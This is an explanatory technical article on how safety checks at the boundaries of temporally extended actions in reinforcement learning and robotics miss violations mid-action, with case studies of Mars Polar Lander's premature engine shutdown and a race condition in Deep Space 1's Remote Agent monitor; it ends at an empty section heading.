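# Safety violations hidden inside temporally extended actions

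## What a check at the end of an action can miss

A temporally extended action is one that a robot or software agent chooses once and that then runs for several time steps, such as "drive to the junction" or "grasp the cup". A primitive action, such as one motor command or one move on a grid, lasts a single step. Spacecraft software, robot planners and learning agents all use temporally extended actions because a plan written in motor commands soon grows too long to compute. The designers of such a system must decide when it tests for safety, and testing only between actions takes the least computation. In this test, called a boundary check, the software examines the state when one action ends and starts the next if nothing is wrong. A mid-execution violation is an unsafe state that the system reaches after an action starts and before it ends. A boundary check misses the violation if the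 system has returned to a safe state by the end of the action.

The usual vocabulary for this subject comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Its standard model of the world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the world is in some state s, the agent picks a primitive action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a numerical reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

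### Options

An MDP in this plain form has no place for "drive to the junction". Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, made one by defining the option, which has three parts:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start the option;
- an internal policy π, which picks the primitive actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

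The agent starts the option in a state in the initiation set I and takes the action that the policy π selects. In each new state, the option either stops, with probability β, or π selects another action. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a robot that docks with its battery charger. The initiation set holds the states in which the charger is in sight, the policy steers towards it, and β equals 1 when the robot has docked or the charger is no longer in sight. A primitive action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so a planner can mix long and short actions. Some options need a step counter, for instance to give up after a fixed time, and for these they let π and β depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

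Sutton and colleagues demonstrate the benefit of options for planning on a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. Each room has two options, one for reaching each of its hallways. The planner computes the value of each cell by sweeping over the grid repeatedly. With primitive moves, correct values spread from the goal by one cell per sweep, but with hallway options and a goal in a hallway, they reach all four rooms in two sweeps. The planner also has less to examine in each cell, because it has two options instead of four moves, and each option has two possible end states instead of four. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of this field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) say that options generally replace hundreds of primitive steps with a handful of decisions. They add that applying the model fewer times also accumulates less of its error. Extra options can also slow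 planning, as in some work that Sutton and colleagues cite.

### What the option model keeps

To plan in this way, the planner needs a forecast of what each option does from each state where it can start. The standard option model has two parts. One is the expected reward over the run,

r(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ ],

where k is the number of steps the option o happens to take. The other is a forecast of the end state,

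p(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ · p(s′, k),

where p(s′, k) is the probability that the option stops in s′ after exactly k steps. A run of 20 steps passes through 19 states between its first and its last. The model keeps the last state, the step count and a sum of rewards, and the 19 drop out.

An option's model omits most of the states the option passes through, but this loses nothing needed for collecting reward. Sutton and colleagues prove that an MDP with a fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process, a decision process whose actions take varying amounts of time, so the known planning methods for such processes carry over with their guarantees. They also say that these methods treat an option as an opaque unit, and much of their paper is about the benefits of looking inside it, including being able to interrupt an option partway through. Safety is another reason to look inside, because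 a safety rule usually concerns all the states of a run, including those the model omits.

### Two routes to cell 10

A robot has to get from cell 0 to cell 10 along a straight row of cells. Cell 5 has an open stairwell with a loose plank across it, and the safety rule forbids that cell whether or not the plank holds. The direct route crosses the plank and takes ten moves. A detour leaves the row at cell 4, passes through three cells of a side corridor and rejoins the row at cell 6, which makes twelve moves. If the robot waits in cell 0 for two steps before taking the direct route, both options always start in cell 0 and end in cell 10 after twelve steps. With γ = 0.9, the forecast for cell 10 is 0.9¹², or about 0.282, in both models. If each step has a reward of −1, the expected rewards are also equal.

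A check that uses only the start, the end and the number of steps cannot distinguish the two routes, because both give it the same input (0, 10, 12). It must either accept both the stairwell route and the detour or refuse both. More data cannot help, since ten thousand runs of each option would produce identical tables. Without the waiting steps, one route would take ten steps and the other twelve, but that difference would help only someone who already knew which route takes ten.

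The danger can also be put into the reward, for example as a penalty of 100 for entering cell 5. With that penalty, the planner will choose the detour over the other route here, but the method works less well when the danger is rare. Leaving discounting aside, a route that enters cell 5 once in a hundred runs loses one unit on average, the same as a safe route that is one step longer, so average reward does not distinguish a small chance of disaster from a small delay.

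*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for household robots that runs in a physics simulator, gives a less artificial example. An agent told to put an apple on a plate uses a stained plate and wipes the stains away afterwards, so the final state looks fine. The benchmark therefore ties each safety condition to a moment before or after a particular risky step. When given a general reminder to consider hazards, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model from 2025, completed 66.5% of the tasks and completed 27.3% safely. That gap overstates what an end check misses, because about three quarters of the conditions concern something to put right after a risky step, such as switching off a stove, and a check of the final state can detect a stove that is still on. The other conditions must hold before the risky step, and later actions can hide a violation of them. The model met 19.4%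 of these conditions.

Newer models are no better at reaching a destination safely. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren et al., 2026) tested eight current models on navigating simulated city streets. In the hardest scenes, with the simulation paused while a model computed its next move, 91.3% of runs reached the destination, but only 19.8% did so without a collision, a hazard or a traffic violation. Nothing moved between actions, so every collision in this mode (3.31 per run on average) happened while an action was running. When the simulation kept running while models computed, the two figures were 94.1% and 0.7%, but about 84% of collisions in this mode happened during that computing time, which is more a problem of slow decisions than of long actions. The benchmark itself also seems to check for some hazards only at the end of an action. It detects oil, water and trip hazards by testing for overlap after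 each action, and if that test uses only the agent's final position, it misses an oil patch in the middle of a four-metre move.

A learning method can even replace the route between two states while the planner describes those states in the same terms as before. In *SLAP* (Liu, Li and Eysenbach, 2025), the planner works with abstract states such as "the robot holds the target block", and an option is a policy that leads from one abstract state to another. The method then uses reinforcement learning to find shortcuts. In one task, a tower of blocks stands where the target block has to go. The hand-written skills take the tower down block by block, whereas a learned shortcut slaps it aside, and the average plan shrinks from 245.8 steps to 79.2. The planner keeps a shortcut if it reaches the right abstract state within a step limit, regardless of what the arm or the falling blocks hit on the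 way. Liu and colleagues concede that execution becomes less predictable and leave safety constraints to future work.

### Where the trouble comes from

The plan for the direct route includes the unsafe state, and the robot follows the plan exactly. Anyone who checked the intermediate states beforehand would find the unsafe state.

A termination condition can also fail. Suppose the robot measures its progress by counting wheel turns, and the wheels slip. The count reaches ten cells when the robot is only at cell 5, so the option stops and the next one begins on the plank. The boundary check relies on the same wrong count, so checking the planned route again would not have helped. The check needs independent evidence of where the robot is. A termination condition that works as designed can still leave the outcome unclear. The docking option, for example, is certain to stop both when the robot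 has docked and when it has lost the charger. More generally, Quartey (2026) notes in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on verifiable robots, that a skill may stop because it succeeded, ran out of time or failed, so stopping does not by itself establish the intended effect.

Even when the plan is safe and the stopping rule is right, the robot can drift off the path because of its low-level controller, the software that turns the plan into motor commands. If the planned detour clears the stairwell by 20 centimetres and the robot strays 30 centimetres towards it, checking every state in the plan would not reveal the problem, because the robot never visits exactly those states. Quartey describes the same limit in formal verification, where a plan is correct relative to its specification and its model of the actions, and whether execution follows that model is a separate question.

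A plan of ten options with 20 steps each contains 200 steps, but a boundary check examines only the ten end states. If each step has an independent 0.001 chance of a violation, one option is safe with probability 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.980 and the whole plan with probability 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.819, so nearly one plan in five contains a violation. If the unsafe states leave no trace, the check catches a bad run only when a violation falls on one of the ten end states. The chance of that is about 0.01, so the check would catch roughly one bad run in eighteen.

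Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, use the general form of this product, in which the chance of staying safe varies with the state and the action and one averages over all the runs the option can produce:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s₀, a₀) × P(safe | s₁, a₁) × … ], up to the option's last step.

Reading the product as a probability also assumes that, once the sequence of states and actions is fixed, safety at one step is independent of safety at the next. Real faults tend to cluster, since a sensor that goes blind at one step stays blind at later ones. If each step has a 0.001 chance of a violation and nothing is assumed about how the steps are related, the probability that the 200-step plan is safe can lie anywhere between 0.8 and 0.999. The figure of 0.819 is therefore close to the worst case.

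### The violation flag and its price

There is a simple way to carry the lost information to the end of the action. Add to the state a variable v that starts as false, turns true at the first unsafe state and stays true:

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ or unsafe(sₜ₊₁).

With a violation flag v added, the planner treats the pair (s, v) as the state. The direct route ends in (10, true) and the detour in (10, false), so their option models differ. A check of the end state alone can then show whether a violation occurred along the path.

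Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, show why one bit is enough to record whether a whole path was safe. If each safe state on the path is assigned 1 and each unsafe state 0, their product is 1 if the whole path was safe and 0 otherwise, so a binary variable can store it. The variable is unnecessary if nothing can leave the unsafe state, as with a crashed aircraft, because the last state already shows whether a violation occurred. It is needed in cases like the stained plate, where later actions remove the evidence.

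The record belongs in the state, where it can affect the next choice, rather than in a log for later inspection. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) describes two paths that cross. Each spends some time in a hazardous region but stays within the permitted total. A robot that switches paths at the crossing can exceed that total, so its move there has to depend on how it arrived. *Sauté RL* (2022) handles such totals with a remaining safety budget that the software updates at every step. This budget is a graded version of the flag.

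Even with a flag for safety violations, a planner needs a rule for using it. Schmid and colleagues study problems where the planner must keep the cost low and stay safe with at least a given probability. If failed runs count towards the cost, and their cost is low, the lowest-cost way to meet the safety requirement is to fail deliberately about as often as it permits. Their simulated delivery robot, which has to succeed with probability 0.6, sometimes gives up on the delivery to save effort. Counting only the cost of safe runs removed that incentive and lowered the average cost of a successful run from 21.8 to 19.7.

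The drawback of the flag is that something has to compute it at every low-level step. In a simulator, this takes a line of code. On a robot, it takes a runtime monitor, which is a process that watches execution. The monitor needs sensors that can detect the unsafe state, and it has to update as often as the controller, which runs much faster than the planner.

Planning software can easily seem to check a condition throughout an action when it does not. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) uses PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, in which a user can require that a condition always hold. "Always" there means in every state of the plan, and a plan has one state before the first action and one after each action. If "drive to the junction" is a single action, then "always avoid the stairwell" applies only at the junctions.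 Even this coarse check makes the planning problem larger, because a compiler adds preconditions and effects to the actions, along with extra facts that record, for example, whether some condition has ever held. Earlier compilers also wrote out a separate copy of an action for each combination of objects, which means 9,900 copies for picking up a two-block tower among 100 blocks. Mantenoglou and colleagues avoid the copying by leaving the objects as variables, but their plans still have no states inside an action.

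The flag can also miss violations that happen between its updates. A robot that moves at two metres per second and updates its flag twice a second travels one metre between updates. Checking that metre requires either a reach tube, which contains every state the action can pass through, or an invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment while the action runs.

### Soundness and conservatism

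A check is sound if it accepts no unsafe plan, and conservative to the extent that it refuses safe ones. Refusing every plan is enough to make a check sound, and accepting every plan is enough to keep it from being conservative, but it is harder to do both. A check that uses only endpoints and durations must either accept the unsafe route to cell 10, which makes it unsound, or refuse the safe detour. A check that also uses an accurate flag classifies both routes correctly.

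Outside such toy cases, the exact set of states an action can reach is rarely known. Many methods instead compute an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain all the reachable states and is usually larger. This keeps the check sound but makes it conservative. If the enlarged set around the detour overlaps cell 5, the check rejects a route that would have been safe. Soundness also depends on the assumptions behind the computation, so a proof that assumes wheels do not slip guarantees nothing when they do.

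Safety and permissiveness, the freedom a shield leaves to the agent, conflict more deeply when the safety rule is a probability threshold. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies shields, components that replace an agent's risky choices with safer ones. It starts from the premise that no shield can provide both the strong safety guarantee and the strong permissiveness guarantee. Part of the difficulty is that the threshold applies to everything the agent might have done, while the shield sees only the current run and must assume something about the rest. A pessimistic shield treats the agent's policy as unsafe until its accumulated safety rises above the threshold, while an optimistic shield starts by treating the policy as safe. Each provides one of the strong guarantees and a weaker form of the other.

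## Mars Polar Lander and the options framework: when an action stops at the wrong time

NASA's Mars Polar Lander is a real and far more expensive counterpart to the robot that miscounts its wheel turns and stops on the plank. The lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, turned its antenna away from Earth as planned to enter the atmosphere, and never made contact again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed the JPL Special Review Board to find out why. The board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the descent engines most probably shut down about 40 metres above the ground.

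The last part of the descent was a temporally extended action with a simple termination condition. According to *Entry, Descent And Landing*, a web page on the mission plan, the lander would drop straight down at a constant speed and turn off its engines when sensors in its footpads detected touchdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of contact, or their thrust could tip the lander over. The software therefore accepted a signal from any one of the three legs.

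### A touchdown signal at 1,500 metres

The JPL Special Review Board reconstructed the probable sequence from the code and from ground tests:

1. About 1,500 metres up, with the lander still hanging from its parachute, the legs unfolded. The movement could make the magnetic sensor in a leg give a false touchdown signal, typically for 5 to 33 milliseconds.
2. The software was already reading the sensors 100 times a second. Two positive readings in a row from one leg set a stored variable, Indicator State, to true. Nothing set it back to false when the signal ended.
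3. About a minute later, the radar measured a height of 40 metres, and the software tested the sensors for faults. It would have rejected any sensor that was signalling touchdown at that moment. The false signal had ended long before, so the sensor passed.
4. The software then enabled engine shutdown, which required a healthy sensor and a true Indicator State. It had both, so it cut the engines.

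The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second at that point. With Martian gravity at 3.71 m/s² and no thrust, its speed at the ground would be

v = √(13² + 2 × 3.71 × 40) ≈ 21.6 metres per second,

after a fall of 2.3 seconds. This agrees with the board's figure of about 22, although another passage of the same report has about 20. The planned touchdown speed was 2.4 metres per second, so the lander hit the ground with roughly 80 times the energy that its designers intended.

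Nobody observed any of this, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The project had decided to spend nothing on work that did not directly help the lander to land. The JPL Special Review Board called this "a defensible project decision, but an indefensible programmatic one", since it left the designers of later landers with no evidence of what caused the loss. The board had little doubt about the engine shutdown but could not rule out six other plausible causes, including a landing site too rough to survive and a parachute that settled on top of the lander.

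Judging by ground tests, the early shutdown was hard to avoid. At 100 readings a second, a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one shorter than 10 milliseconds never does. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The longest false signals lasted 26.5 milliseconds in the first test and 25 in the second, so both would have caused an early shutdown.

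Several precautions had failed before launch. The system requirements forbade any use of the sensor data above a set height, but the software requirements omitted this rule. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error hid the sensors' response. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. An engineer later exposed the fault while testing the 2001 lander. The engineer pressed a touchdown button too early, let go of it, and was surprised to see the engines shut down later anyway.

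In options terms, the termination condition depended on history. It tested whether a leg had signalled touchdown at any time since monitoring began, when it should have tested whether the lander was on the ground. The violation flag also stays set once triggered, which is correct because a later safe state does not undo an earlier unsafe one. But a touchdown indicator should describe the lander's current state, so it must be able to reset. For the 2001 lander, the programmers added a line that sets Indicator State to false before each new evaluation.

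The fault test at 40 metres was a boundary check, and it worked as designed. It examined the sensors, which were fine, between one phase and the next. The error was in a stored variable that the test did not read. Strong evidence against a touchdown was also available to the software, which enabled the shutdown only because the radar had just measured an altitude of 40 metres.

A stricter signal test would have been a poor substitute for the missing line, because it makes an early stop less likely but a late one more likely. Five positive readings in a row span 40 milliseconds, which is longer than the typical false signals. But after a real touchdown, the fifth reading can come as late as 50 milliseconds, which uses up all the time allowed for stopping the engines.

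### What the check sees in each case

The lander's engines stopped too early. An option can also stop too late, never stop, or stop in a state from which the next option cannot start.

When an option stops early, the boundary check still runs, but sooner than planned. As with the miscounted wheel turns, the check needs evidence other than the signal that stopped the option, such as a radar height, to detect the mistake. Detection is useful only while the system can still respond, and the lander had 2.3 seconds to do so.

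When an option stops too late, the harm may be over before the check runs. A delivery robot that overshoots a junction, rolls into traffic and reverses to its mark still ends in the right place. An option may also run correctly but reach a goal that stopped making sense halfway through, and its end state would still pass the check.

An option that never ends never reaches a boundary check, so a supervisor that waits for the check receives no alarm. From outside, a robot circling forever looks the same as one on a long errand. The planner may not detect the problem either. As Sutton and colleagues point out, a method that updates an option's model only when the option ends cannot learn a model of an option that never ends.

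Even an exact model can fail to distinguish such an option from a reliable one. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and γ is 0.9. One docking option always docks after seven steps. Another docks after one step with probability 0.531 and otherwise circles forever. The forecast for the docked state is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478 for the reliable option and 0.9 × 0.531 ≈ 0.478 for the unreliable one, and the expected reward is about −5.2 for both. Discounting lowers the forecast for a late arrival just as a chance of never arriving does, so the model gives the planner no basis for choosing the reliable option.

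The boundary check works best when an option ends outside the next one's initiation set, because that depends only on the end state, but the software has to make the comparison. Sutton and colleagues define the sequence "option a, then option b" so that b is left out if a ends where b cannot start. A program that follows this definition literally will skip b without reporting a fault. A robot that detects the mismatch still needs an action it can take from that state, or at least needs to be in a state where stopping is safe.

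### Reconsidering at every step

Nothing obliges an agent to wait for an option to end. Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent which reconsiders its choice along the way does at least as well, as measured by expected return, the discounted total of future rewards. Let μ be the policy that chooses among options. Partway through option o, after a history h that has led to state s, compare two values:

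- Qμ(h, o), the expected return from continuing o until it ends and following μ from then on;
- Vμ(s), the expected return from dropping o now and letting μ choose again.

The interrupted policy μ′ makes the same choices as μ but may also stop an option whenever Qμ(h, o) < Vμ(s). By the interruption theorem, Vμ′(s) ≥ Vμ(s) in every state, and the inequality is strict wherever μ′ has a non-zero chance of interrupting an option.

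To prove it, Sutton and colleagues first allow interruption during only one option, after which the agent follows the old policy μ. Runs that never meet the interruption condition are unchanged. In the others, the agent receives Vμ(s) at the moment of interruption instead of the smaller Qμ(h, o). One interruptible option followed by μ is therefore at least as good as μ throughout. The same argument applies to each later option, and repeating it indefinitely replaces μ with μ′ everywhere without ever lowering the value.

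One test of interruption was a navigation task with seven landmarks, where each option steers straight to one landmark and ends there. The best plan that ran every option to completion took 600 steps, and interrupting options cut this to 474. The best possible path in primitive actions took 425, so interruption removed 72% of the avoidable steps. In another task, a controller had to move a mass from position 0 to position 2, using one option that brings it to rest at 1 and another that brings it to rest at 2. Running the options to completion took over 200 steps, while interrupting them took 121 because the mass no longer had to stop halfway. Interruption adds little computation, since the planner has already worked out the values being compared.

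The theorem helps with a danger only to the extent that the reward penalizes it. If the reward contains no penalty for the stairwell, the plank does not lower Qμ, and the agent has no reason to turn back. Interruption can even introduce a violation. In the landmark task, the agent saved steps by cutting corners, which took it off the lines between landmarks. If an engineer had placed the landmarks so that those lines avoided a stairwell, and had checked every state on them, the interrupted policy would leave the checked path. The theorem also assumes correct values, so an agent that overestimates an alternative may switch to something worse.

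### Learning when to stop

An agent can also learn its termination conditions. Option-critic, which Bacon and colleagues introduced in 2017, adjusts both the internal policies and the termination conditions of a set of options to increase the return. The options tend to shrink until they last a single step. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that primitive actions are enough to solve any MDP optimally, so return alone gives no incentive to keep longer actions. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, trace the shrinking to the update rule, which compares the value of the current option with that of the best option available. The current option can never be better than the best one, so the update can raise the probability of stopping but never lower it.

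An early remedy was a deliberation cost, a penalty η for switching options. The learning rule then favours stopping only when another option beats the current one by more than η. In *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), agents trained with this penalty kept their options for longer and ended them mainly at intersections, where they had a decision to make. If η exceeds anything the agent could gain by switching, the first option runs for the whole episode. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty with one learned for each combination of state and option. The agent learns this penalty from differences in value, so it doesn't account for dangers that the reward omits.

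A boundary check covers every state if each option lasts one step, but only the last state if one option runs for the whole episode. The shrinking of options, which researchers regarded as a defect, therefore closes the safety gap. The deliberation cost reopens it by making options longer, for reasons unrelated to danger.

Liu and Jing doubt that termination conditions learned from return are worth having. They trained option-critic on a four-room grid, along with a version that had to stop every option after one step. In a variant where the agent has to find the shortest path, the expected number of steps to the goal fell from 962.5 with one option to 117.4 with eight. With forced stopping it fell from 963.2 to 122.5, so the benefit of extra options did not come from their length. When the reward came only at the goal, learned termination shortened training episodes by 12% to 24% with two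 options and lengthened them by 11% to 37% with eight. In their neural-network versions, learned termination neither consistently helped nor consistently hurt.

They also prove a worst-case result for agents that explore when selecting options but not when deciding whether to stop. The stopping rule can prevent such an agent from trying alternatives. On some problems, the agent then loses at least (T − 2)/64 in reward over T steps, whereas stopping at every step limits the loss to the order of log T. These results concern stopping rules trained on return and do not address what an agent could learn from a separate safety signal.

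### Subgoals that go out of date

In many hierarchical systems, an upper level sets a subgoal and a lower level pursues it for a fixed number of steps. *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues, 2022) describes a ship that must pass a drawbridge that opens at irregular times. The ship cannot reliably predict the openings when it begins its approach, and it reacts too late if it reconsiders only on reaching its subgoal.

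Their method has the upper level propose a subgoal at every time step. If the upper level chooses partly at random, the method reuses the random number that produced the current subgoal, so that the proposal doesn't differ from the current subgoal merely by chance. It then applies one of two tests. The value test ends the current action if the proposal's estimated value exceeds the current subgoal's by more than a set fraction of the usual spread in those values. This is the comparison from the interruption theorem with a margin added, and the margin has much the same effect as a deliberation cost.

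The target test compares the velocity of the current subgoal with that of a newly proposed one. Each subgoal has a target and a time for reaching it, which together give a velocity. The method ends the action if the two velocities differ by more than α times their average magnitude, where α is a threshold between 0 and 2. If the ship is heading east at one metre per second and the new subgoal would send it north at the same speed, the difference is √2, or about 1.41, times the average, so the ship changes course for any α below that. Opposite directions give a difference of 2 times the average, the largest possible.

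Both tests depend on an upper level that learned from reward, so they react more reliably to an obsolete goal than to a dangerous one. Bortkiewicz and colleagues do remove one way for an agent to underestimate danger. Many hierarchical methods discount future rewards by the number of upper-level actions before them instead of by elapsed time. Suppose a disaster with a penalty of 100 lies 20 steps ahead and γ is 0.9. If the agent divides the wait into four long actions, the penalty counts as 100 × 0.9⁴, or about 66. If it divides the same wait into twenty short ones, the penalty counts as about 12. The agent can therefore reduce the discounted penalty by choosing shorter actions, without avoiding the disaster. Discounting by elapsed time, as in the standard option model, gives about 12 in both cases.

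### Lane changes that end when the forecast turns bad

De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, put the safety rule directly into the definition of the option. Their simulated car drives on a three-lane highway, and its options include changing lane to the left or right, which takes about five seconds. If Safe(s) means that the manoeuvre looks safe from state s, they change the initiation set I and the termination set T, the states in which the option must stop, to

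I′ = { s in I : Safe(s) } and T′ = T together with { s : not Safe(s) }.

The car can begin a lane change only if the forecast is good, and it abandons the lane change as soon as the forecast turns bad. The software evaluates Safe at every time step with the latest positions, so it does not have to compute these sets in advance and can end the manoeuvre if a danger appears partway through.

The forecast uses a braking criterion. If two cars both brake as hard as they can, the gap between them must stay above a safety margin:

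min( Δx, Δx + v_L²/2b − v_F²/2b ) > Δx_safe,

where Δx is the present gap, v_L and v_F are the speeds of the leading and following car, and b is their maximum deceleration. With a gap of 40 metres, speeds of 25 and 30 metres per second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the cars would come to rest about 23 metres apart. The software applies this criterion to the present state, to an estimated state at the end of the manoeuvre, and to interpolated states in between.

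The software estimates the end state crudely, by moving its own car to the target position and speed instantly and leaving all other traffic where it is. During a five-second lane change, a car approaching from behind 5 metres per second faster gains 25 metres, which the estimate omits. The braking criterion allows for some of the speed difference, and re-evaluation at every step corrects the positions, but the correction may come when the car is already between two lanes.

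For that situation, the car has an emergency option that it can start in any state. This option brakes as hard as the safety limits allow and holds the car's lateral position. If the forecast permits, a lane-change option can also return the car to the centre of its original lane. The car therefore always has a next action when an option ends early, though that action is only as safe as the situation allows.

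De Cooman and Suykens compared four designs: a baseline that steers with continuous actions at every step, two designs that use only options, and a hybrid that sets its speed at every step but changes lane through options. They trained each design ten times with different random seeds. The hybrid earned the highest average reward and varied least between runs. No car crashed during training or evaluation with any design.

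That record is weak evidence of what the modified initiation and termination sets contribute. The baseline, which has no lane-change options, did not crash either, because limits derived from the same braking criterion restrict its actions at every step. The options did make steering more consistent. Their lane changes reliably took about five seconds, while the baseline's varied widely and were often abrupt. The other cars in the simulator also followed fixed, deterministic rules, which makes them easier to predict than human drivers.

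### Timeouts

The simplest defence against an option that never ends is a time limit, enforced with a step counter. A maximum duration also helps in proofs, and some safety methods assume one, such as Ascari and colleagues' option shielding.

A timeout stops an option that would otherwise run forever, but it stops it late, and someone has to choose the limit. If a grasp succeeds with probability 0.1 at each step, a limit of 20 steps cuts off 12% of attempts that would eventually have succeeded. A limit of 44 steps cuts off fewer than 1%, but it also lets a jammed gripper keep pushing for all 44 steps, and the timeout can't prevent a violation that happens during them.

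A timer also ends an action regardless of where the system is. A lane change that stops on schedule may stop between lanes, and a lander that cut its engines after a fixed time could fall as Mars Polar Lander probably did. A condition tied to the cause of the delay can work better. De Cooman and Suykens noticed that a nearly stationary car could remain in a lane change indefinitely, so they end the manoeuvre when the car's speed drops below 3 metres per second.

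The timer may also fail to run out. Mars Polar Lander had a timer that was meant to switch it to a backup radio receiver if no command arrived from Earth for a set time. The JPL Special Review Board found two errors in it. After landing, the software started the countdown only if a command had arrived since touchdown, so if the receiver had failed during the descent, the timer would never have started. The timer also took 24 hours to run out, but it restarted whenever the lander woke from sleep, and the lander never stayed awake that long. The remaining safeguard was a sequence of commands, due to begin a few days after landing, that would switch receivers at a fixed time. If the lander entered its protective safe mode first, it would cancel the sequence.

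## The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1: a monitor that could miss a broken condition

Software can enforce a timeout with only a clock, but to stop an action when a condition it relies on fails, it has to monitor that condition for as long as the action runs. NASA's Remote Agent, an experimental program that planned and carried out the activities of the spacecraft Deep Space 1 during one week in May 1999, had a runtime monitor of this kind. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues analysed the monitor two years before the flight and found that it could stay idle when the event it was waiting for occurred, as they describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

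### Locks, a database and a daemon

Operators on the ground gave the Remote Agent goals, such as an hour of navigation work every day or at most twelve hours of thrust from the ion engine. A planner turned the goals into a schedule of tasks. A separate component, the executive, broke each task into commands and ran several tasks at once. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of photographing asteroids. The executive commands a series of snapshots and checks that the camera stays on the whole time, which makes "camera on" an invariant of that task.

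Before a task tried to bring about such a property, it had to lock it in a shared table. The lock prevented one task from switching off a camera that another was switching on. The table also recorded which tasks to interrupt if the property failed. A database listed the properties that were true on board, according to sensor readings and a diagnosis program. A property counted as broken if a task had locked it and achieved it but the database no longer listed it. The table needed a separate mark for "achieved" because a task locked "camera on" before the camera was on. Without the mark, the monitor would have raised a false alarm at the start.

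A background process, called a daemon, slept until the table or the database changed, then compared the two. If it found a broken property, it interrupted the tasks that depended on that property, and the executive tried to restore it, sometimes with a repair from the diagnosis program. If that took too long, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe waiting state and requested a new plan. A repair could also break something else. The engine nozzle and the solar panels shared an electronics board, so resetting the board to fix the engine temporarily cut off control of the panels.

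This design can detect a camera failure between the first snapshot and the last, which a boundary check could miss. It also uses almost no computing time while nothing changes. However, it depends entirely on the signal that wakes the daemon.

### The gap between the test and the wait

The daemon ran in a loop, comparing the table with the database and starting a recovery if a property was broken. Because a signal has no effect on a process that is already awake, the daemon then checked whether anything had changed in the meantime. Database changes and lock changes each had a counter that went up by one with every signal, and the daemon stored the sum of the two. If the current sum matched the stored one, it went to sleep. Otherwise it stored the new sum and ran the comparison again.

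The counters reveal any change that happens during the comparison, but not one that happens just after the daemon has read them. Havelund and colleagues found the following sequence, shown here with invented numbers and the camera as the example:

1. The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds no broken property.
2. It adds up the counters and gets 12. The stored sum is also 12, so its next instruction is to sleep.
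3. Before that instruction runs, the computer switches to another process. The camera loses power, the database drops "camera on", and the sum rises to 13. A signal wakes every process that is asleep and waiting for a database change, but the daemon is not yet asleep.
4. The computer switches back to the daemon, which goes to sleep.
5. The photography task carries on with the camera off.

The next change of any kind would wake the daemon, which would then find the camera off. But if that change is the camera coming back on, the daemon will miss the violation. It has the same weakness as a boundary check, because it compares only the state of the table and the database at the time it runs. Even without the lost signal, it would miss a property that failed and recovered during a single comparison, because the counters record that something changed but not what.

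Havelund and colleagues proposed putting the test and the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code that the computer may not interrupt to run another process. A property can then break only before the test, when the sums will differ and the daemon will check again, or after the daemon is asleep, when the signal will wake it. The critical section has to end in the same step that puts the daemon to sleep, or no other process could run and send the signal.

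Another repair would be to keep each event in a queue until the daemon reads it. An early signal would then wait for the daemon, and a brief failure would stay on record after the property recovered. The daemon would have to remove each event after handling it. Otherwise it could act on an old event, as Mars Polar Lander's software probably did with a touchdown signal that was a minute old.

### Five errors in a 500-line model

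The team found the lost signal with SPIN, a model checker. A model checker explores every state a model can reach, including every order in which concurrent processes can take their steps. In April and May 1997, the team modelled the core of the executive, reducing about 3,000 lines of LISP code to 500 lines in SPIN's language. The model covered operations on the lock table, with only a few tasks and properties to keep the number of states manageable. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one week. SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, in 0.5 to 20 seconds.

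The team checked two properties:

- **Release:** a task releases all of its locks before it terminates.
- **Abort:** if the database and an entry in the lock table become inconsistent, every task that relies on the lock terminates, either by itself or because the daemon aborts it.

In temporal logic, where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", the abort property is

□( property broken → ◇ tasks informed ).

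The analysis found five errors. Three of them, including the lost signal, violated the abort property, and one violated the release property. The fifth made some code run twice, which was a minor inefficiency.

The daemon caused the release error by interrupting a task after correctly detecting a broken property. The programmers had expected such interruptions and had protected each task's code so that an interrupted task would still release its locks, but they had not protected the code that released them. If a property broke just as a task was about to release its lock, the daemon interrupted the task and it ended with the lock still in the table. A leftover lock on "camera on" could then block later tasks that needed the camera off. Clean-up code therefore has to work even if it is interrupted at any point.

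The Remote Agent's programmers thought that testing would probably not have found these errors. All the errors in the model were also in the LISP code, so SPIN raised no false alarms. It could still have missed errors, because the team simplified the code by hand and did not prove that the simplification preserved every error.

### The deadlock of May 1999

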